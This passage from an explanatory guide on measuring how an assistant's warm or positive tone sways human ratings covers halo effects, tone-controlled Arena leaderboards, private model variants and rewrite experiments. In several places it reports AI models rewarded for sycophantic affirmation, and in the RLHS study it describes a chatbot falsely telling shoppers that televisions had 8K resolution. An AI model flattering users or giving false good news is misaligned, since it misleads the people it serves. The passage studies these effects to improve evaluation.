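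Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues counted only comments from earlier conversations, although they added this analysis after writing their plan and call it exploratory. For tone, this pattern suggests asking people whether they want the assistant to open with a sympathetic sentence, instead of giving them a slider for "warmth", which may mean something different to each person.

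Even good information about individuals didn't help much in predicting their choices. A model fitted to everyone's ratings ordered two answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy. Adding comments on length and formatting raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better statistical model with no personal information raised it by 1.11.

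Participants also rated their reasons for choosing an answer. These reasons closely matched how they had perceived the answer but had little connection with its measured features. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists who ran the lecturer experiment, argues that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgments. A rater who writes "I chose this because it was more helpful" may be reporting a real impression, but may not be able to tell whether it came from the answer's content or its kind opening.

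### One score or several

A developer can ask raters to score each quality separately instead of asking for reasons. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets include separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. With these scores, the developer can see why raters preferred an answer and choose how much each quality should count. A tone policy needs both, because a developer can't use a single preference to ignore warmth in a code review and require it in a reply to someone who is grieving. However, separate scores cost more to collect (Hosking and colleagues paid twice as much for error checks as for overall scores), and a rater's opinion of one quality can affect the score for another.

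In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found that one kind of error in an answer affected how raters judged others. Their instructions told raters to judge each kind of error separately, and to judge factual accuracy regardless of what the user had asked, so an answer to the wrong question should have lost marks for relevance but not for accuracy. But raters also marked such answers more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then expected to find errors.

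They also varied how confident the answers sounded by giving five language models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the three researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
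|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors as the answers became more assertive, while the crowdworkers found fewer. A developer relying on the crowdworkers would have concluded that the assertive answers were the most accurate.

The researchers base their figures on roughly 60 answers per tone, from models available in 2023, and acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims and may have contained different kinds of error. Warmth may affect accuracy scores less than assertiveness does, or not at all, because a kind tone doesn't suggest that the writer knows the subject, as a confident tone does, so a developer has to test warmth separately.

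### Planting errors to measure leakage

The developer can control the errors by planting them. An editor inserts one false statement into a correct answer, such as that the houseplant boxes cost £18 to fill and post when the user's plan gives £22. The editor then writes a warm version and a plain version, with the same error in the same place. Each rater sees one version and scores its accuracy. If tone doesn't affect the accuracy score, raters should catch the error equally often in both versions.

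Suppose raters catch it in 62% of warm answers and 74% of plain ones. These numbers are invented. The gap is 12 percentage points, but chance could produce some of it. With *n* answers of each kind, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{n} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{n}}$$

With 100 answers of each kind, the margin is about 13 points, so the interval runs from −1 to 25. Because that includes zero, the developer can't tell whether tone had any effect. With 300 of each kind, the margin falls to 7 points and the interval runs from about 5 to 19, which is good evidence of leakage. To measure a gap of 6 points with the same relative precision, the developer would need about 1,200 of each. If a test with 300 of each finds no gap, there could still be a leak of up to 7 points.

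The formula treats every judgment as independent. Three hundred judgments by ten raters contain less information than 300 by different people, because one inattentive rater affects thirty of them. Similarly, planting the same three errors a hundred times each shows little about how tone affects other errors. The errors should also vary in difficulty, because tone can't make much difference when nearly everyone catches an error or nearly everyone misses it.

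The test also needs warm and plain answers with no planted error, to measure how often raters report errors that aren't there. Suppose they do so for 6% of the correct warm answers and 18% of the correct plain ones. The 12-point gap then appears even when there is no error to find, so raters are more reluctant to criticise warm answers in general. It would be wrong to conclude that warmth makes them overlook mistakes. Tone affects the accuracy score either way, but closer reading would help only if raters were overlooking mistakes. Requiring raters to quote the sentence they think is wrong may help with general reluctance.

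The same test can show whether a new rating form reduces leakage, but it needs more data. Suppose the old form has the 12-point gap and a new one has none, with 300 warm and 300 plain answers tested under each. The interval for the improvement runs from about 2 to 22 points. With half as many answers, the interval would include zero.

### Users, outsiders and experts

The person who asked the question knows what they wanted and can say whether a sympathetic reply felt sympathetic, while outsiders have to guess. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compares users' and outsiders' ratings of chatbots designed for empathetic conversation. It finds that outsiders' ratings don't match users' own, and that outsiders agreed little with one another. The paper recommends prioritizing users' ratings for such subjective qualities.

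That recommendation makes sense for measuring the user's experience. For measuring merit, a gap between users' and outsiders' ratings doesn't show which group is mistaken, because users may want validation. For the houseplant plan, a developer could ask the user whether the tone was welcome, and ask an outsider who has the page of costs but no personal stake in the business whether the reply caught the £2 loss. Only the woman whose father has died can say whether the reply comforted her, but an outsider can still check it for invented details about him.

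Experts can catch errors that outsiders miss. Hosking and colleagues marked answers generated without any instruction about tone as factually wrong nearly five times as often as their crowdworkers did. The researchers weren't specialists in every topic, and part of their advantage may have come from checking more patiently. Longer checks by ordinary raters might close some of the gap, but a question about drug interactions would still need a pharmacist.

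Expertise doesn't necessarily protect raters against the halo effect. A pharmacist who is sure of the right dose will mark a wrong one as an error whatever the answer's tone, but may be more forgiving of a friendly answer in a borderline case. Experts should therefore take the planted-error test too. Because experts are expensive, a developer can send them a random sample of answers and use their ratings to estimate how many errors the other raters are missing in warm and plain answers.

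### Hiding the tone until the facts are checked

One design keeps tone from swaying raters' judgments of accuracy by having them check an answer's claims before they see the full reply. An editor or a language model first reduces the answer to a list of claims. For the warm and candid houseplant reply, the claims would be that each box costs £22, that it sells for £20 and that the plan isn't ready to launch. The rater marks each claim right or wrong, and the form locks those marks. The rater then sees the full reply and judges how well it explains the problem and treats the user.

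Hosking and colleagues provide some evidence that the order of questions matters. One group of raters checked answers for errors before giving an overall score, and another gave only an overall score. For almost every kind of error, the first group's overall scores were more closely related to the errors reported. Looking for errors first apparently made raters take them more seriously. But the first group saw the answers with their original tone, and in error checks of this kind raters missed more mistakes in assertive answers. Asking about accuracy first probably improves the overall score, but keeping tone from affecting the accuracy score requires hiding it from raters.

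A list of claims leaves out the explanation that connects them. A developer who wants raters to judge that explanation too can have each answer rewritten in neutral prose. The warm, candid reply would then become plain and candid, and raters would compare the content of answers written in the same voice.

Neutral rewriting removes regard but should leave affirmation in place, along with any praise that tells the user something about the work. "The plan is sound and the price is right" is a claim, and deleting it would hide the fault that raters need to find. Because affirmation stays, users can still reward an answer for agreeing with them, so an outsider still has to judge the affirmation.

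The rewriting can introduce errors. A language model may correct a mistake, or turn "this might be a drug interaction" into "this is a drug interaction". Someone should compare the claims before and after rewriting in a sample of answers, preferably including some with planted errors to check that the errors survive. The rewritten answers should also stay close to the originals in length, because length had by far the largest coefficient in the PRISM reanalysis. An editor who cuts a warm paragraph may change the votes by making the answer shorter.

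Where the tone policy requires warmth, the developer still needs ratings of the original reply. Raters can judge from a neutral version of a reply to a bereaved woman whether its claims are justified, but that version lacks most of what made the original good or bad.

### Waiting for the consequences

All of these designs ask for a judgment before anyone knows how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried delaying the judgment. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. For one version, a judge compared conversations as soon as the shopper had decided what to buy. For the other, the judge first learned something about how the purchase had turned out. During training, a language model simulated both the shoppers and the judge.

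For the final test, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people and gave each a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants questioned one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product. The value of each decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

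| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots. Those ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either, although one was leading people into bad purchases. For that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a participant's first rating and the value of the decision. In one example, it claims that two televisions have 8K resolution when neither does, while the other chatbot says that none of the options has it.

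The harm in this experiment came from false good news about products, and Liang and colleagues didn't vary warmth. Delayed ratings should therefore help most against affirmation, where the user eventually finds out that the plan was unsound. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the chatbot trained on delayed ratings scored 0.667 and the other 0.700, a much smaller difference than in the shopping test. A kind sentence in front of accurate advice might be rated as highly after the outcome as before it, and it should be if it helped the user act on the advice.

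Participants in the test learned the outcome within minutes and spent none of their own money. Real outcomes may take months and depend partly on luck. A sound business plan can fail because a supplier goes bankrupt, and the business owner may then rate good advice poorly.

Raters can be shown a simulated outcome instead of waiting for the real one. For the houseplant plan, the rating form could follow the advice with a short account of what happens next, in which a user who launches at £20 has sold 400 boxes by spring and lost £800. Liang and colleagues stress that the simulator must not rely on the assistant's reply. The reply can affect what the user decides to do, but the simulator should work out the result of that decision from the costs alone, so that an optimistic reply can't produce an optimistic forecast. This works when someone can calculate the consequences of a decision. A message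 about a father's death offers no such outcome to calculate, so ratings of the reply will still depend largely on how it felt to read.

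## Estimating the effect of tone in ratings already collected

Developers often inherit ratings that were collected without attention to tone. The raters were asked only which answer was better, and it is too late to question them. But the text of the answers is still available, so an analyst can check whether warmer answers tended to win, estimate by how much, and subtract that amount from the scores. This method, called tone control, avoids the cost of new raters. It is risky because tone was not assigned at random, so whatever made an answer warm may also have made it better or worse.

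### Adding tone to the Bradley-Terry model

Much of the public data comes from Arena, the site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. It has also gone by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Its rankings come from a Bradley-Terry fit that gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. In 2024 the site's researchers, Li and colleagues, added terms for length and formatting to the fit, and an analyst can add tone in the same way:

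$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

*s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two models, and σ is the logistic function, as before. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature. For the label "warm", it is 1 if only A's answer is warm, −1 if only B's is, and 0 if both or neither are. Each γ is how much a feature adds to the log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

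The analyst labels the tone of every answer, takes the difference within each pair, and fits all the scores and γs to the votes together. Suppose the fit gives model A a score of 0.2, model B a score of 0.3, and warmth a γ of 0.4. When only A's answer is warm, the total is 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.3, and A should win 57% of the votes. When the tones match, the total is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and A should win about 48%. The adjusted scores therefore predict votes between answers of the same tone, which is not quite the same as measuring merit.

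The estimate of γ depends on models that vary their tone, because the fit can compare a model's results when it is warmer than its opponent with its results when it is not. A model that is warm in every answer provides no such comparison, so its adjustment relies entirely on how tone was related to votes for other models.

Features that are counts need scaling. The original post, *Does style matter?* by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, divides the difference in length by the total length of both answers. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) is then much smaller between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The post also puts the features on a common scale so that readers can compare their coefficients. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. With all four features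 in the fit, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

### Arena's sentiment control

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emojis to these features. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model labeled each conversation very positive, positive, neutral, negative or very negative. The researchers instructed it to ignore the user's messages and judge the chatbot's manner, not how cheerful the subject was. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and highly encouraging, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or clearly critical. The researchers counted emojis separately.

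They fitted the votes once with length and formatting included, and once with only tone and emojis.

| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | – |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

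Every answer has exactly one tone label, so a tone coefficient can only be interpreted relative to the others. Positive answers did better than neutral ones in both fits, but the gap was smaller when the fit included length and formatting. Some of the apparent benefit of a positive tone was therefore associated with longer or better-formatted answers. Emojis made almost no difference.

With the full adjustment, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena describes the models that fell as having strong stylistic and emotional appeal. But these changes don't show how much tone contributed, because the adjustment also covered length, whose coefficient was about eight times the one for very positive tone. Several Claude models had also already risen in 2024, when the adjustment didn't include tone.

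### What a 64% win rate means

LMArena also counted how often answers with one tone beat answers with another, without adjusting for anything. Each row below gives the share of votes won by answers with the tone on the left.

| | v. very negative | v. negative | v. neutral | v. positive | v. very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
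| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58. Leaderboards often use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400/ln(10), or about 174 points, and 0.58 is about 100 points. In a close ranking, 100 points could separate a leading model from one far down the table.

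The 64% compares answers by different models, and the more positive models may also have been better, so it does not show that a developer could gain 100 points by making a neutral model very positive. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and found that newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta used a positive tone more often than older ones. Newer models also tended to win more votes, so a raw comparison counts the effect of any other improvements as an effect of tone.

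LMArena's own examples of the labels show how tone and merit can go together. Its example of a "negative" answer is a reply to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has. The chatbot scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then says she has seven sisters, when the right answer is one. A voter who rejected this answer might have been objecting to the error rather than the tone.

The coefficients give a rough idea of how much remains after adjustment. LMArena doesn't report how common each tone was, but we can assume that a tenth of the answers were very positive, half were neutral, and the tones of paired answers were unrelated. For a label given to a share *p* of the answers, the difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of √(2*p*(1−*p*)), which is 0.42 for very positive and 0.71 for neutral. If each coefficient is the change per standard deviation, moving from neutral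 to very positive adds 0.029/0.42 + 0.026/0.71, or about 0.10, to the log-odds. A very positive answer would then win 53% of the votes against an equally good neutral one, a lead of about 18 Elo points instead of 100. This smaller figure may still not be the causal effect of tone, because the fit adjusts for which model wrote an answer but not for whether that answer was right.

### Why very negative answers sometimes won

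Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked for abuse, with messages such as "Roast me", and preferred the model that complied. Harshness is part of the task in these cases, so adjusting for it only as tone would remove merit from the score.

Another possibility is that some of these answers were bluntly correct. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, a chatbot is asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It says that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. Voters may have preferred that to a polite answer that accepted the premise. LMArena doesn't test either explanation or report how many comparisons each win rate is based on. If the 54% came from 200 votes, its margin of error would be about 7 points, and very negative answers might not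 beat neutral ones.

Caoui's estimates are consistent with people wanting harshness on some requests. He used three tone labels, and when he assumed that everyone had the same taste for tone on every request, negative answers did about as well as neutral ones (coefficient −0.016, standard error 0.045). When he let tastes vary between people and requests, the average coefficient fell to −0.337, which means negative answers would win only about 42% of votes against neutral ones. That could happen if models mostly used a negative tone where users wanted it. The simpler analysis would then have hidden how much people disliked it elsewhere.

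### Whether Arena still adjusts for tone

LMArena announced in April 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category of its leaderboard. Arena still offers style-controlled rankings, which it produces by adding features to the Bradley-Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. Its public descriptions don't establish that tone is one of those features. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind the leaderboards, mentions style control but not sentiment, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* doesn't mention sentiment control in its entries from 21 April to 26 October 2026. Current Arena scores may therefore still include a bonus for tone.

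Arena uses the same technique for other biases. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the fit. Adjusting for position is safer than adjusting for tone. If the site chooses at random which model appears on the left, the answers there are no better on average than those on the right, so any advantage must come from position.

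### What other votes show

Preference data collected for training often don't record which model wrote each answer, so an analyst can't fit model scores. Sharma and colleagues' 2023 regression used only 23 features of the answers, with plain names such as "truthful". GPT-4 compared each pair of answers and gave every feature a value of 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

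The strongest feature's effect of about 6 percentage points is equivalent to about 42 Elo points. Agreement with the user stayed among the best predictors when Sharma and colleagues varied the analysis, though it wasn't always the best. They combined agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with the user's implied beliefs because the fit couldn't reliably separate the two. Empathy was also among the features, but in discussing the results they concentrate on agreement and truthfulness and draw no conclusion about warmth.

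Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked at a larger part of the same Anthropic data, about 169,000 pairs. The correlation with whether raters chose an answer was about 0.017 for its sentiment score and about −0.007 for politeness markers. These near-zero correlations suggest that neither cheerful wording nor polite phrases had much influence by themselves.

Oprea and Bâra's method could have hidden a somewhat larger effect. A correlation across all answers includes differences between topics, so it may compare a winning answer about a funeral with a losing one about a wedding. If nine-tenths of the variation in sentiment came from the topic, the correlation within pairs would be about three times as large, or 0.05, which is still small. The dataset also stores each answer with the preceding conversation. They report an average length of about 950 characters,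 much longer than the final replies they print as examples, so their scores may include earlier text that both answers share.

One of those examples shows why warmth and approval need separate labels. A user says drinking a lot makes them feel much better. The rejected reply begins by saying the assistant is glad the user is enjoying the alcohol. The chosen reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness in moments of stress. The rejected reply was both warm and approving, and a single sentiment score wouldn't show which quality put the rater off.

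Caoui's study adjusts for the most variables. He fitted a statistical model to 85,257 Arena votes on English conversations, with a score for each AI model and terms for length, formatting, readability, confidence and tone. The table shows his estimates for positive tone, converted to the share of votes a positive answer would win against a neutral one, next to LMArena's unadjusted figure.

| Estimate | Share won by positive answers | Elo points |
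|---|---|---|
| LMArena, unadjusted | 59% | 60 |
| Caoui, adjusted for model and other style features | 54% | 31 |
| Caoui, with tastes also varying by person and request | 51% | 9 |

The two analyses used different labels and votes from different periods, so the adjustments may not explain the whole drop from 59% to 54%. The drop from 54% to 51% is easier to interpret because both estimates come from the same data. Letting tastes vary between people barely changed the estimate, but it fell when Caoui also let tastes vary with the content of the request. On average, positive tone had a coefficient of 0.18 in casual conversation, 0.11 in requests for practical guidance and −0.10 in coding. A developer who subtracted one average bonus from every score would therefore subtract too little in conversation and penalise warmth in coding, where voters already disliked it.

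Individual tastes also seemed to differ widely. Caoui estimated a standard deviation between people of 0.43, around an average of only 0.05. If tastes follow a bell curve, about 45% of people would prefer a neutral answer to an otherwise identical positive one. The PRISM reanalysis, by contrast, found little variation between people in their taste for cheerful wording. Arena's voters include many engineers and researchers, and Caoui calls his paper a preliminary draft, so neither the average nor the spread is a safe guide to how a particular assistant's users would vote.

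### When adjustment corrects a ranking, and when it spoils it

An invented example shows the main danger of tone control. Two models, Ash and Birch, compete for votes. Ash is warm in 20% of its answers and Birch in 90%. The analyst estimates that warm answers score 0.5 higher than plain answers from the same model, and so subtracts 0.5 times each model's share of warm answers from its score.

| | Ash | Birch | Ahead |
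|---|---|---|---|
| Score before adjustment | 0.40 | 0.55 | Birch |
| Score after adjustment | 0.30 | 0.10 | Ash |
| Merit, if warmth wins votes without improving answers | 0.30 | 0.10 | Ash |
| Merit, if the warm answers are better by 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Birch |

If voters simply like warmth, the adjustment corrects the ranking. But suppose that both models are warm when they have understood the user's situation and plain when they haven't. Voters then prefer the warm answers because they are better, and tone itself has no effect on the votes. In that case, the adjustment removes Birch's credit for understanding its users and ranks the worse model first. The votes are identical in both cases, so the analyst can't use them to determine which ranking is right.

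The coefficient for warmth roughly combines the effect of tone on votes with the effect of any extra merit in the warm answers. For questions with known answers, an analyst can look for the second effect by adding correctness to the fit as another feature. If the coefficient for warmth then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, most of the original figure came from warm answers being right more often. If it stays at 0.5, it is more likely to reflect tone, but the warm answers might still have been clearer or more complete.

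The analyst can also have experts grade a sample of answers without seeing the votes. If the adjusted ranking matches their grades less closely than the unadjusted ranking does, the adjustment is probably removing merit. Where the tone policy requires warmth, the experts need to judge the whole answer and not only its facts, or the comparison will make subtracting the warmth look more accurate than it is.

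### When the labeller counts agreement as warmth

Tone control also depends on what the labels measure. Caoui gives "this is a terrible idea" as an example of negative sentiment, but the sentence is both blunt and a verdict on the user's idea, which may be correct. LMArena's definitions have a similar problem because they include "mildly critical" in the description of a negative answer and "highly encouraging" in that of a very positive one. A language model following them could reasonably label the plain and affirming houseplant reply positive, because it says the plan is ready to launch, and the plain and candid one negative.

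If the measure of tone counts agreement as positive tone, the coefficient for positive tone includes users' preference for being told they are right. An analyst might then report that users prefer warmth when they mostly prefer agreement. Adjusting for tone would usefully reduce the reward for telling users that a bad plan is sound, but it would also reduce the reward for saying so when the plan is sound. The measure would also give different tone scores to two replies that open with the same friendly words if their verdicts differed.

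A developer can check for this with the four houseplant replies and a few hundred similar sets. The two warm replies should get the same label, and so should the two plain ones. If the labels change with the verdict, the labeller is responding to affirmation. The developer can then label regard and affirmation separately and include both as features in the fit. People should also check a sample of the labels, preferably including some for sarcastic praise, which uses warm words but isn't warm.

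### Private variants and the Llama 4 Maverick case

A ranking depends on which models developers choose to enter, as well as on how the ratings are analysed. Caoui notes that Arena tests some models privately before release, and cites research arguing that unequal access to its data may favour large providers. A company that can test many versions in private and publish only the best version's score will tend to publish a score that is too high.

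Suppose a company tests 20 versions with equal merit, and chance alone moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 8 Elo points. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points above that version's true score. If the versions also differ in manner, and voters' taste for those differences moves the scores by a standard deviation of 15 points, the combined standard deviation is 17 and the winner will lead the average by about 32 points. About 7 of those points are luck and would disappear if new voters tested the winner again. The other 25 would remain because voters like that version's manner. By choosing the winner, the company selects for manner, even though no version is more useful than the others. Tone control would remove only the part of the 25 points that its labels captured.

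The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick shows how far the model in a ranking can differ from the one people use. Meta entered it on Arena in 2025 but released a different version to the public. In an unadjusted fit of Arena votes printed in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the experimental version scored 1067, placing it in the top ten, just behind Grok-3 at 1071. Among the nine Meta models in Caoui's charts, it wrote the longest answers and used a positive tone most often, after adjustment for the subject and date of the conversation. One would expect these qualities in a version chosen to please voters, but they don't show how Meta chose it.

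In Caoui's estimates, the experimental version still scored higher than the released Maverick after he adjusted for length, formatting and tone. It may have been better in ways that mattered to users, or it may have had a kind of charm, such as jokes or a chatty rhythm, that three tone labels and a count of lists don't measure. We can't tell which from votes on its answers. Either way, its score isn't a fair measure of the version that people could download.

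Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in its April 2026 version, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. That rule helps prevent a mismatch like Maverick's, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from testing 20 versions privately and releasing the one that voters found most charming. To detect that, an evaluator would need to know how many versions the company had tested and collect new votes on the released one. A lower score in the new votes would suggest that luck had helped that version win, but a similar score could still be due to its manner.

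## Testing tone by experiment while holding the content fixed

In an experiment, researchers can decide which answers are warm instead of guessing from old votes why one answer was warmer than another. If two versions of an answer give the same facts and advice and are randomly assigned to raters, a consistent difference in ratings must come from tone. But it is hard to write two versions that differ only in tone.

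### Rewriting an answer twice

An editor can add a kind sentence by hand, but a test may need hundreds of pairs, and a language model can produce them faster. But the model also tends to make changes nobody requested. Suppose the plain houseplant reply had begun "It isnt ready yet, each box cost £22". A model asked to make it warmer would probably add a kind opening and correct the grammar. If raters preferred the new version, they might be rewarding the corrected grammar rather than the warmth.

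Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting each answer twice. They designed the method to find out what reward models respond to, but an experimenter can use it to prepare answers for people too. For an answer that starts out plain, it works like this:

1. The experimenter asks a language model to add regard to the answer and change nothing else.
2. The experimenter asks the same model to take the regard out of the new version, again changing nothing else.
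3. Raters judge the versions from steps 1 and 2. Nobody rates the original.

Both versions now have corrected grammar, so grammar can't explain a preference between them. If the answer starts out warm, the model first removes the regard and then puts it back. Writing *R* for the average rating, *W* for a rewrite that adds regard and *P* for one that removes it, the estimated effect of warmth on an answer *y* is

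$$R(W(y)) - R(P(W(y))) \quad \text{if } y \text{ was plain}$$

$$R(W(P(y))) - R(P(y)) \quad \text{if } y \text{ was warm}$$

Suppose raters give a misspelt original 4.0 out of 7, a warm rewrite 5.0, and a version of that rewrite with the warmth removed 4.6. The effect of warmth is the 0.4-point difference between the two rewrites. Comparing the warm rewrite with the original would give a full point, because it would also count the 0.6 points gained from tidying the text.

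The experimenter averages these differences separately for answers that began plain and answers that began warm, because the two averages can differ. A developer considering making a curt assistant kinder needs the effect on plain answers, while one considering toning down a gushing assistant needs the effect on warm ones. If the effect is 0.2 for plain answers and 0.6 for warm ones, and 70% of the answers began plain, the overall average is 0.32.

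The rewriting model's other changes cancel out only if two assumptions hold. The model must make the same incidental changes, on average, whether it adds or removes regard, and those changes must affect ratings equally in warm and plain answers. Either assumption could fail for tone. When the model adds regard, it may also soften "Raise the price" to "You might want to look at the price", then make the advice firm again when it removes the regard, so that the softer advice appears only in the warm version. Raters might also accept polished prose in a plain answer but find it insincere in a warm one.

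A second rewrite may also add changes. The version that matches the original's tone has gone through the model twice, and the other version only once. Using equal numbers of plain and warm originals should roughly balance the extra changes between the two tones.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. They then estimated how much starting with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which should be hardly at all. In one example, the first rewrite corrected the errors and raised the score from −7.6 to −5.6, and the second rewrite left it at −5.6. Comparing originals with single rewrites made starting with a vowel appear to lower the score, and this apparent effect grew as the reviews contained more errors. Comparing first and second rewrites gave an effect near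 zero however many errors the reviews contained. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

### Checking what else changed

Rewriting twice doesn't help if the instruction specifies the wrong change. Reber and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of chatbot replies and change nothing else. In one reply, it changed potatoes, tomatoes and okra from popular choices to unpopular ones, so a rater who marked down the new version might be objecting to a false claim rather than to the tone. When a reply had no clear sentiment, GPT-4o sometimes added one. For example, it changed "perfectly square" to "frustratingly square" in a question about folding clothes.

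The instruction should therefore ask for expressed regard instead of positive sentiment. It could read: "Add one or two sentences that show care for the user. Keep every fact, verdict and recommendation, and keep each as firm as it is now." Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test can then list the facts, verdicts and recommendations in each version and how firmly the version states them. The experimenter repairs or drops any pair whose lists differ. The experimenter should also record which pairs are dropped, because harsh verdicts may be the hardest to deliver warmly, and without them the experiment would test warmth only in easy cases.

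The experiment also needs to control for length, because expressing warmth adds words. The kind opening in the houseplant reply adds 14 words to a reply of 25, and longer answers earned clearly higher ratings in the PRISM data. The experimenter can give the plain version a neutral opening of the same length, such as "This answer looks at what each box costs and what you charge for it." Raters may find that sentence pointless, which would make the warm version look better than it should. A third version with no opening would show how much the filler affects ratings.

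A separate group should also rate how warm each version sounds. Many people in Li and colleagues' coaching study didn't notice when the coach's tone changed. If raters can't tell the two versions apart, "no preference" only shows that the rewriting failed.

### Showing the versions to raters

The experimenter can show each rater both versions side by side or only one. A side-by-side comparison is sensitive because the versions differ only in tone, so even a slight preference for warmth can decide the vote. But a rater who notices that only the opening differs may guess the purpose and answer accordingly. Showing each rater only one version avoids this and is closer to how users see answers, but it needs more raters because differences between generous and strict raters add noise. A developer who wants to know how tone affects its training data should use the same format it uses to collect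 that data. In either format, the experimenter should randomize which version appears on the left or which one a rater sees.

Raters should answer at least three questions: how good the answer is, how much they like the assistant, and whether they would use it again for a similar problem. The quality question should come first, because a question about liking draws attention to tone, and it should use the same words as the developer's normal rating form. If warmth raises liking but not the quality rating, raters are keeping the two apart and the developer has little to correct. If warmth raises both, asking what the reader would do next can help tell a halo effect from a real benefit.

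### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose raters compare *n* independent pairs and have no preference. The share choosing the warm version will then vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. By the usual 5% standard, the experimenter reports a preference only if the share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. Suppose the true preference is 55% and the test should detect it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. The 55% then has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold:

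$$0.05 = \frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Solving this gives an *n* of about 780. The table shows the same calculation for other preferences. Its last column uses the idealised training formula that Shapira and colleagues analyse, with a β of 10 and two replies that are equally likely at the start.

| True share preferring the warm version | Tone bonus on the Bradley-Terry scale | Pairs needed | Warm reply's share of output after training |
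|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 190 | 98% |
| 69% | 0.80 | 50 | over 99% |

Training hard on the ratings would amplify even a 55% preference for the warmer response, but a test with 100 pairs would probably miss a preference that small. Its 95% interval would extend about 10 points either way, so a result of 55% would be compatible with anything from 45% to 65%. Showing that tone makes little difference also takes a large test, with about 1,070 pairs for an interval of 3 points either way.

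These figures assume independent pairs. If 20 people vote on each of 39 pairs, votes on the same pair will tend to agree, because some kind openings are more appealing than others. If the correlation between those votes is ρ and each pair gets *m* votes, a total of *n* votes is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a ρ of 0.1, the 780 votes are equivalent to about 270. Writing 780 pairs and getting one vote on each is better, and is practical when a language model does the rewriting.

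### Crossing tone with affirmation

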